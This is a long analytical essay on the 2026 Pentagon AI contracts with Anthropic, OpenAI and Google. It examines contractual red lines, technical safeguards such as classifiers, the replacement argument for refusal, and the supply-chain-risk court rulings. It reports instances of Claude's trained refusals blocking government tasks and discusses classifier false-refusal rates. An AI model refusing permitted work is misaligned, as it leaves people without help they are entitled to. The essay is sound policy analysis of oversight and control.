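Developers can answer that the law does not yet cover what their models make possible. Amodei's example is the location data that the government can buy without a warrant. Rozenshtein agrees, noting that surveillance law is much older than any machine that could watch millions of people at once. The Pentagon could therefore keep strictly to "any lawful use" and still do something that Congress never considered.

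Rozenshtein sees that as a reason to legislate. A law can close the gap for every model the Pentagon buys, not just for one company's model. Slotkin's clause on the origin of data would close it for purchased records. The committee's text is closer to becoming law, but its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills. Congress may therefore pass rules on autonomous weapons, where the Pentagon already has a policy, and leave the gap that worries Amodei largely open.

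Until Congress acts, a developer's condition may be all that prevents a harmful but legal use. This seems a good reason for a company to insist on one, and Rozenshtein's principle allows it to, as long as the government may buy elsewhere. The developer could respect Congress's authority by promising to reconsider the condition once Congress has voted on that use. If it still objected, it could stop selling. OpenAI says it supports legislation on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a company that means this should be willing to let the law replace its own terms.

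### Four questions of fact

People who agree that Congress should decide can still disagree about what a careful developer should do in the meantime. The answer depends partly on whether a developer's conditions bind the military. If they don't, contract limits can't make military AI safer, and the Pentagon has less reason to fear a company's veto. The answer also depends on what refusal achieves. Rozenshtein expects the government to replace a company that holds out, but a public refusal might still push Congress or other companies to act.

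Both the participation argument and the safety engineers' objection depend on whether military testing has improved since the developers became involved, because careful suppliers should have had some visible effect on how the Pentagon checks its systems. Hegseth and the developers also both cite a race with China, so it matters whether staying ahead requires these companies to supply the military at all.

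## Do a developer's conditions bind the military?

A developer's condition binds the Pentagon if it stops officials from doing something they want to do and could otherwise do lawfully. Whether a condition can do this depends on its wording, who interprets it, whether the developer can block a forbidden use as it happens, and what the developer can do afterwards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all negotiated over these points in early 2026, with very different results.

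The public has not seen the full text of any of these terms. OpenAI has published extracts from its agreement. Google's terms are known only from quotations in The Information, a technology news site. Anthropic never got the terms it asked for, so the evidence for them is the company's statements and reports of the talks.

### Three sets of terms

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* described the company's demand as "two exceptions" to the lawful use of Claude, one for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and one for fully autonomous weapons. Such exceptions apply even when the use is legal. Anthropic's earlier contract terms had similar limits. A federal appeals court, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), described contractual prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance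 of Americans".

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, relying partly on private sources, writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* on his blog thezvi that the talks depended partly on small points of wording. The Pentagon offered to keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought this would let officials escape the restriction. By Mowshowitz's account, the Pentagon was ready at the end to drop most uses of that phrase but insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. If he is right, Anthropic's condition on surveillance would have bound the Pentagon, because it would have ruled out something officials wanted to keep.

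On February 27, OpenAI signed an agreement that permits "all lawful purposes" and then describes limits, mostly by citing laws and Pentagon policy. On March 2, after a public backlash, OpenAI announced two additional sentences about surveillance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the change but had not yet formally signed it.

Google's April agreement permits "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm*. It also requires Google to help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

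| | Anthropic (sought) | OpenAI (February 27, with March 2 additions) | Google (April, as reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where legal | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance |
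| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | May not "independently direct" them where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" them "without appropriate human oversight and control" |
| Who interprets the limits | Less dependent on the Pentagon, because the limits stand apart from its rules | Mainly the Pentagon, because the limits refer to law and its own policy | Mainly the Pentagon; Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions |
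| Technical control | Still under negotiation when talks failed | OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safeguards | Google must help adjust them on request |
| Remedy for a breach | Not public | OpenAI says it could end the contract | None reported |

### What the wording allows

Under the extracts that OpenAI published, its model may not direct autonomous weapons on its own "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The prohibition applies only where another rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons may not require it. That policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and allows officials to approve weapons that choose their own targets.

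Suppose the Pentagon approves a drone that decides which vehicles to hit after an officer launches it over a battlefield. Anthropic's exception would bar Claude from being used in it, but OpenAI's clause would not bar OpenAI's model, because no policy requires a person to control that drone's choice of target. OpenAI's third red line, on high-stakes automated decisions, has the same weakness, because the contract applies it only to decisions that existing authorities already reserve for a person.

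The February text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that this did not prevent the use of personal data bought from brokers. The March additions mention "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". On this point OpenAI's terms may go beyond current law, which lets agencies buy and analyse such data.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, said in comments thezvi quotes that the new language was an improvement if both sides carried it out in good faith. Carson co-founded a political fund that Anthropic partly finances, so he had no obvious motive to flatter OpenAI. He then played the part of an "evil" Pentagon lawyer looking for a way around the new language.

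Carson's imaginary lawyer argues that "surveillance" has a technical meaning in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which the clause cites. In that law it concerns intercepting communications, so searching records the government has bought would not count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" imply ongoing activity, so a single search for people who visited a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York would be allowed. Even the phrase "the Department understands" might be weaker than a plain prohibition.

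The argument about FISA is probably the weakest of these. The act defines "electronic surveillance", whereas OpenAI's clause refers to "domestic surveillance" and mentions bought data. If bought data could never count as domestic surveillance, that mention would have no effect, and courts usually avoid such readings. But the Pentagon would apply its own reading first, and a court might never hear the case.

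The main addition opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which could mean that the ban agrees with the law or that it extends only as far as the law does. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, takes the second view in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). She argues that OpenAI's terms define their limits through authorities that the Pentagon interprets, so the phrase isn't an independent prohibition.

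The same sentence only forbids "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance. An analyst might ask a model to map the contacts of a suspect in Yemen and get back a detailed profile of the suspect's cousin in Michigan. The government could call the profile incidental to a foreign inquiry. Tillipman warns that "intentionally" may "swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include foreseeable results like this, or has procedures for handling them. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), a former Pentagon official who worked on military AI called the word a "get out of jail free card".

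OpenAI also says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, won't use the company's services without a new agreement. That assurance is not in the two sentences OpenAI published. Carson told The Intercept he didn't believe it was in the contract, because it would keep the model out of urgent intelligence work on Iran. When asked for the wording, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, said she didn't agree that she had to share it.

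Mulligan had also wrongly told a questioner that the Pentagon had no legal authority to obtain or analyse commercial data at scale. The Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval. A company that misjudges what the law permits may also misjudge how much a contract that refers to the law protects it.

The fullest version of Google's clause is in eWeek, which quotes The Information. The parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. "Should not" may only express an expectation, whereas contracts normally use "shall not" to create a duty. The clause can also be read as allowing mass surveillance with appropriate oversight.

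Google's text is broader than OpenAI's in that it mentions "target selection", which could cover software that proposes targets to a human planner. But the planner's review of those targets may be enough to count as "appropriate" oversight.

Google also has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Lacking that right need not cancel a limit on a whole category of use. Anthropic distinguished the two when it wrote that its exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and that operational decisions belonged to the military. The distinction is hard to keep in practice, because a developer enforces a category limit by blocking particular requests, some of which may come in the middle of an operation. Google's duty to adjust its filters settles most such conflicts in the Pentagon's favour.

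### Does OpenAI's contract freeze the law?

In response to the worry that the Pentagon could rewrite its own rules, OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so its models must stay within the current standards even if the government later relaxes them. If so, the contract would impose a real limit. Hegseth's January memo created a board that can waive requirements that are not in statute, and the contract would keep those requirements in place for OpenAI's models even if the board waived them.

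The published text gives this claim only limited support. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Tillipman notes that the contract cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, January 25, 2023, which suggests a fixed version. The contract's references to surveillance authorities have no such wording. Whether those versions are fixed depends on language that OpenAI has not released, such as a phrase adopting each law as it stood on a certain date.

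Also, the date appears in the sentence about testing, while the sentence that restricts autonomous weapons refers only to "Department policy". The contract could therefore keep the 2023 testing rules in force while the rules on human control change. Keeping the whole directive in force would also keep its gaps, including the undefined word "appropriate".

### What a developer can do about a breach

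The Pentagon's 2025 awards to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were other transaction agreements, a flexible type of government contract often used for prototypes. OpenAI did not say what kind of contract it signed in February 2026. The files the government released in September include a February 27 amendment to OpenAI's 2025 award, which suggests the classified work comes under the same kind of agreement.

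Ordinary federal contracts are subject to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard clauses, and to the Contract Disputes Act. Tillipman explains that a contractor must usually keep working during a dispute and seek relief later, generally in money. Other transaction agreements fall outside both the regulation and the act. The parties can include a disputes procedure but don't have to. A developer's options when it objects to a use therefore depend on what it negotiated.

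This freedom can also help a developer, which can negotiate restrictions into the agreement. Restrictions on government customers are common. Tillipman writes that when an agency buys commercial software ordinarily, the supplier's standard terms apply by default, including its usage policy. Procurement law therefore doesn't support the view that a supplier shouldn't limit how the military uses its product. But the Pentagon can bargain over those limits, and it is a powerful customer.

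The public can't easily follow the result. Jack Poulson, who writes about military technology contracts, notes that other transaction agreements are exempt from disclosure on the government's main spending website.

Even a contract clause that merely restates the law has some value. OpenAI generally could not go to court to defend another person's Fourth Amendment right against unreasonable searches, but if its contract requires the Pentagon to respect that right, the company could treat a violation as a breach.

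The remedy OpenAI mentions for a breach is ending the contract. Suppose an office uses the model to sort bought location data in May, and OpenAI finds out in August. The Pentagon's lawyers reply that this isn't surveillance. OpenAI can argue, perhaps for months, or withdraw its model, but the office has had the results since May. This is why Tillipman calls termination "not a substitute for governance."

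A developer's threat to leave might still deter a breach if the Pentagon relies heavily on the model. But in that case the government might not let the developer withdraw it. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep Claude until it had a replacement. If the model is easy to replace, the Pentagon would lose little if the developer left. The threat is strongest when losing the model would be disruptive but not an emergency.

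A developer's conditions can be harder to enforce when the military gets its model through an integrator. Claude reached the Maven targeting platform through Palantir, under an arrangement separate from Anthropic's own $200 million agreement, so the officer using Maven is Palantir's customer. If that officer crosses one of Anthropic's limits, Anthropic's direct claim may be against Palantir, which can enforce the limit against the Pentagon only if their contract contains a matching term. A developer can therefore have strict conditions in its own agreement while weaker ones govern the product soldiers use. Tillipman concludes that nobody can judge whether a red line is enforceable without knowing which contracts apply.

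### Control through the technology

Under a written clause alone, the Pentagon can proceed with a prohibited use and the developer has to complain. Technical safeguards are stronger because they can stop the use when someone attempts it. OpenAI runs safeguards in the cloud, which it calls its "safety stack", with cleared staff as an additional check. If one of its classifiers blocks a request, the Pentagon has to complain, negotiate or go elsewhere.

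Tillipman thinks this safety stack may be the most meaningful protection OpenAI has. She finds it ironic that the Pentagon rejected Anthropic because it did not want a private company constraining the military, then accepted an arrangement that appears to give OpenAI considerable control over how its model works in practice.

OpenAI said its approach was stronger than those of other labs, which it said had relied mainly on usage policies. This seems unfair to Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for classified networks, also had trained refusals, classifiers that could block or flag requests, and engineers who helped with deployment and could monitor queries. He did not know whether the contract guaranteed these arrangements or the Pentagon merely allowed them.

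Anthropic later claimed much less control in court. In a filing described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company said it had no visibility into its model, no technical control and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed it. At a hearing in California, its lawyer said Anthropic could not change a deployed model's functions or access to it. S&P Global reported that the government's lawyer did not dispute this and conceded there was no evidence that Anthropic could update the model without the Pentagon's consent.

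These accounts are partly compatible. A filter installed alongside the model can keep refusing requests even if the developer can no longer see or change it, and an on-site engineer may see queries only while the customer allows it. But each company also had a reason for its emphasis. OpenAI was reassuring its critics that it had control, while Anthropic was defending itself against the charge that its control made it a danger to military operations.

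Anthropic's filing weakens the idea that cloud deployment alone gives a developer control. Claude also ran in a cloud, on Amazon's servers. Control depends on who operates that part of the cloud, what data leaves it, and whether the developer has a contractual right to see the data and change the safeguards. OpenAI says it has the control it needs, but the published extracts don't contain the clauses that would prove it.

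Another problem with classifiers is that when forbidden requests are rare, most of the requests they flag can be harmless. Suppose military staff send a million requests, of which ten cross a red line. A classifier that catches 99% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will probably catch all ten, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. If it blocks everything it flags, about 99% of its refusals will be mistakes. If it sends flagged requests to cleared staff instead, they will have about 1,010 classified requests to read, and the forbidden ones may already have gone through. The developer can reduce false alarms by flagging fewer requests, but the classifier will then miss more of the forbidden ones.

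### Who wins when a safeguard blocks a lawful request?

OpenAI's agreement permits all lawful purposes, and the company claims full discretion over its safeguards. The two conflict if a classifier blocks a lawful use. Tillipman says that which one prevails depends on unpublished contract language.

OpenAI could argue that its safety stack is one of the "well-established safety and oversight protocols" to which the permission is also subject. The Pentagon could answer that those words mean its own protocols, and could also cite Hegseth's January instruction to use models free of usage-policy constraints on lawful military work. Tillipman thinks that instruction can reasonably apply to technical controls as well as written ones.

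thezvi describes a stricter view that made both sides in the Anthropic talks care so much about wording. On this view, a developer that agrees to all lawful use may not deliberately build a safety stack that refuses lawful and otherwise safe requests. A written exception would give the developer the right to enforce it with software. Without one, the software might itself breach the contract. Mowshowitz does not vouch for this reading, but it suggests that a technical safeguard and a contract clause work best together.

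Altman's remarks to OpenAI's staff suggest that he expected to rely on bargaining. Tillipman reports that he hoped the best models would make the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". That may work while OpenAI's models are clearly better than its rivals', but it protects the company much less if another supplier offers a similar model with fewer refusals.

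Axios reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, in contrast to the discretion OpenAI claims. Google can advise against a change, but the reported terms give it no clear right to refuse one. A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

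### Does the cloud rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI wrote that it was "confident that this cannot happen" when asked whether the Pentagon could use its models to power autonomous weapons. Its main technical reason is that such weapons would need a model running on an edge device, such as the drone itself, and the agreement covers only cloud deployment.

The restriction does exclude some weapons. A drone that must find a target after an enemy has jammed its radio needs its software on board. A weapon that shoots down missiles may not have time to send images to a data centre and wait for an answer.

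But under Directive 3000.09, a weapon counts as autonomous if it picks its own targets, wherever its computer is. A model in a data centre could read images from several drones, choose targets and send back instructions over a working link, while simpler software on each drone handled the flight and final approach. A delay of a few seconds would hardly matter if the target were a parked truck. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the cloud-only condition made no difference, because any such use of its models would run in the cloud anyway.

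Smaller models can already do the work that has to happen on board a weapon. The Intercept cites a New York Times report from August 2026 on fully autonomous drones guided by machine-learning software running on Nvidia chips. So a cloud-only rule limits how the Pentagon could use OpenAI's model in a weapon but doesn't make such use impossible. Preventing the remaining uses depends on classifiers and staff recognizing that a stream of requests is being used to direct weapons, and on the contract letting them stop it.

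### The files released in September 2026

The contract files that The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit could have settled some of these questions, but the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27 amendment is fully redacted. It might set out what the company can monitor and when the government can override it, or it might equally describe how the Pentagon supervises its own staff.

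The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received for Google and xAI, but their agreements may still have one. The government had released OpenAI's contract for classified networks but had not yet released the equivalent contracts for the other companies.

Another document, a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003, caused a dispute. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) revealed that it includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

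OpenAI denies accepting the clause. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the signed agreement does not include it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft.

A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official then told Biddle there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the actual contract.

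The government's first answer is evidence against OpenAI's account, but a lawyer could have gotten a version number wrong. The files do establish that the Pentagon wanted the clause. If OpenAI got it removed, that is a modest example of a developer improving its terms through negotiation. If the clause stayed in, OpenAI's claim to full discretion over its safeguards would be much harder to believe.

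The request may have been less sinister than it sounds. A commercial model that refuses to discuss explosives is of little use to a bomb disposal team, and a classifier with many false alarms would frustrate people doing permitted work. But the visible wording sets no numerical limit for "minimal" and does not distinguish mistaken refusals from those that enforce a red line.

### What a developer can see

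A developer can't enforce a condition if it doesn't know that someone has broken it. The war with Iran shows how little a developer may know. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that Central Command used Claude in its bombing campaign, including for "target identification", even after Hegseth had ordered the military to stop using Anthropic's products. Tillipman cites the Washington Post's report that Claude was generating proposed targets inside Maven.

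Neither report shows a breach of Anthropic's terms. As far as anyone has shown, people were still selecting the targets. Amodei had also listed operational planning among Claude's existing uses. Anthropic's two exceptions would have applied only if the military had removed people from the decision, and Anthropic might not have been able to tell whether it had.

When asked whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the Minab school strike, Amodei said he did not know. His answer is consistent with Anthropic's statement to the court that it could not see how the Pentagon used a deployed model. It is also a serious admission for a company that bases part of its case on safety, because a developer that can't find out whether its model contributed to a disaster can't correct the fault or warn other users.

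OpenAI says its cloud deployment lets it verify independently that the Pentagon respects its red lines, though it accepts that its view may be limited in highly sensitive settings. It has published no figures on blocked requests and no examples of uses it stopped. There is no public record of Anthropic enforcing its limits either, though perhaps nobody tried to break them. According to thezvi, nobody had complained that Claude refused a request it should have accepted, and Anthropic had not objected to anything the military did with it.

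If a developer can't see a misuse, it depends on someone in the military to report it. The former Pentagon official who spoke to The Intercept doubted that a one-star general could raise such a problem without the defense secretary reassigning the people involved. Neither the published extracts from OpenAI's agreement nor the reported terms of Google's protect an officer who tells the company that its conditions have been broken.

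## What happens when a developer refuses

A developer that can't see how the military uses its model can still refuse to supply it. Google declined to renew its Project Maven contract in 2018, and in February 2026 Anthropic refused to give up its two red lines. Neither company ruled out all military work, and the Pentagon found other suppliers both times. Defenders of taking part expect this, and argue that refusing only passes the work to a less careful developer.

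### The replacement argument

The philosopher Bernard Williams described the problem in his 1973 essay "A Critique of Utilitarianism". George, a newly qualified chemist with poor health and small children, can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague tells him that the research will go on regardless. If George turns the job down, it will probably go to another chemist who has no such scruples and would pursue the work with more zeal. If only results matter, George should accept, because his family would have an income and the weapons would arrive more slowly.

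Williams thought it was a mistake to treat this answer as obvious. He argued that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, and that a theory attacks George's integrity if it tells him to set aside his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would lead to a better outcome. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind when it told a federal court that removing its limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded" (quoted in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). That would be a reason to refuse even if xAI were certain to take over the work.

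If results are what matter, a company's position differs from George's. George would make the laboratory less dangerous only by working without enthusiasm, whereas a careful developer says it will do the job more safely. George also has no public reputation that could benefit the laboratory.

### A simple test

Suppose a developer cares only about reducing harm, and leave aside any benefits of the military's using its model. If the developer refuses, there is some chance, *r*, that the military finds a replacement, whose model then does an amount of harm *H*. If there is no replacement, this use of AI doesn't happen. The expected harm from refusing is therefore *r* × *H*. If the developer takes part, its own model does harm *h*, and its good name adds a further harm *L* by making officials or the public accept things they would otherwise have questioned. Taking part does less harm only if

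*r* × *H* > *h* + *L*

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | *r* | *H* | *h* | *L* | Harm from refusing | Harm from taking part | Less harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good safeguards, no added legitimacy | 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 8 | Taking part |
| The developer's name adds legitimacy | 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 10 | Refusing |
| Weak safeguards | 0.9 | 10 | 9.5 | 0 | 9 | 9.5 | Refusing |
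| Refusal leads the replacement to accept stricter limits | 0.9 | 8.5 | 8 | 0 | 7.65 | 8 | Refusing |

Even when a replacement is certain (*r* = 1), taking part helps only if the careful developer prevents more harm than its reputation adds. Defenders of taking part usually stress that someone else would do the work, which is the easiest part to show. It is much harder to show that *h* is well below *H*, and nobody seems to have measured *L*.

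The chance of replacement, *r*, also depends on what other developers do. If OpenAI, Google and xAI each sell because the others would, each company's decision helps justify the others'. The employees who signed the open letter in February 2026 were in effect trying to lower *r* by getting every developer to hold the same limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was counting on *r* to stay high. At a meeting on February 24, he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from", according to the Northern District of California.

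The answer can also differ by use. Several companies can supply a model that summarizes reports, so *r* is close to 1 for that use. It may be much lower for a fully autonomous weapon, if other developers also refuse or their models aren't good enough.

### Google leaves Project Maven

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to cancel its Project Maven contract and promise never to build technology for war, and several resigned. Nolan recounts that Google's leaders resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract.

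The employees won their first demand, and the AI principles that Google published that year met part of the second. Nolan writes that the protest also made the company wary of any project for the defence industry. That caution lasted for years but was gone by April 2026, when Google agreed to classified work.

Other contractors continued working on Maven, and Palantir built it into the targeting platform that US forces used in the war with Iran. No public account suggests that the Pentagon tested Maven more carefully, or limited what it did, because Google had left. The change of supplier may have delayed the programme, but nobody has published an estimate of the delay. Anthropic, a company known for its caution, later supplied Claude through Palantir to the programme that Google's employees had not wanted to work on.

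The work continued and grew without Google, but this supports the replacement argument only if Google was the more careful supplier, which is unclear. Google had no published AI principles when it took the Maven contract, and it wrote them because its staff objected. If the staff had kept quiet to preserve the company's influence, Google would have had no such limits to bring to the work.

### Anthropic keeps two limits

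The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began in the autumn of 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon said Anthropic would have to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

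The Pentagon had not previously treated these limits as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it the July 2025 contract. The Northern District of California found it undisputed that the limits were purely contractual.

Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December 4 until March 4. On January 15, Amodei wrote that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations.

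Michael had a different impression. He said in a court declaration that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, described this as an offer to allow exceptions. But to an officer under attack, having to phone a supplier for permission would look much like a veto. Michael's declaration is the best support in the court record for the Pentagon's complaint, although it comes from one of the parties and concerns an exception that nobody is known to have requested.

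At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military's other partners. Hegseth said he might instead obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods it needs for national defence.

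Amodei rejected the demand on February 26 and called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. The threats make sense as bargaining, where all that matters is how much each would hurt Anthropic, but they are harder to reconcile as an assessment of whether Claude was safe for the military to use.

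At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defence.

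Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract again, writing "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the letter notifying it of the designation that same day. Michael's email suggests that the remaining gap was small, or that he thought so, but it doesn't show which side had moved.

### Two laws and two rulings

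Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. One law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The second law's wording is easier to apply to an American company that openly insists on its contract terms.

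Judge Lin ruled on the first law on August 27, 2026, and found for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

Her main reason was that the evidence didn't fit the accusation. In a four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a way into deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of how the company had behaved in the press. Lin thought the government's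 conduct contradicted its stated fear of sabotage, since it had considered forcing Anthropic to supply Claude, had kept negotiating after the designation, and was still discussing work on a newer Anthropic model, Mythos.

Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier. Her ruling protected Anthropic from punishment without restoring its contract or giving it any say over how the military uses AI.

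The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge under the 2018 law. On April 8, during the war with Iran, it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military gets AI in wartime, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon then reviewed the designation and reaffirmed it in early June, according to Miller (2026), *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

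On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Anthropic admitted that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether Claude would work as needed.

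Lin's order makes both pieces of evidence look weaker. It describes one set of refusals in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in the operation abroad. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about ethics or reliability, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

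The majority did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm, because it read "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. Its decision depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential and not over Anthropic's support for regulating AI.

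The majority's opinion defers to the government throughout. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail. The majority thought it was for the president and the defense secretary to "balance the competing risks", according to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. But much of the worry applies to every supplier. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI that replaced it are black boxes too.

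Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts through deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk once it is "willing and able" to enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

Whoever is right about the statute, Henderson's warning matters a great deal for the participation argument, because a developer whose safeguards can stop a forbidden use is better able to "deny" the military something than one with only a written promise. The safeguards OpenAI runs itself are probably the strongest protection in any of the known agreements, but they could expose it to the same designation if it used them to block a lawful request. OpenAI is safer from that designation than Anthropic was as long as the Pentagon is content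 with how it uses its safeguards.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the majority's rule gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also said that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, though the majority had found that the company received both promptly enough. A week later, former defense secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians backed the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

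The case was still open in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably hear it, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### How fast the replacements came

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, within hours of the designation (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*). xAI also accepted the "all lawful use" standard in early 2026. Google followed in April, and on May 1 the Pentagon announced a wider group of suppliers. By then Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms, according to Nolan.

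Signing a contract is much faster than replacing a model that other software depends on. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. On September 10 Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would move by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Maven and Palantir's other work had switched months earlier. By Michael's account, the move would take about seven months, roughly a month longer than planned.

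Anthropic's refusal was never meant to leave the military without AI. Amodei had offered to help with the handover, and the Pentagon kept using Claude during the transition, including in the war with Iran. If the Pentagon had instead lost Claude on the day of the designation, it would have gone seven months without a model, about a fifth of a three-year period. Even with a certain replacement, the effective value of *r* over those three years would have been about 0.8 instead of 1. With *H* at 10, the expected harm from refusing would have fallen to about 8, the same as the careful developer's own harm in the first row of the table.

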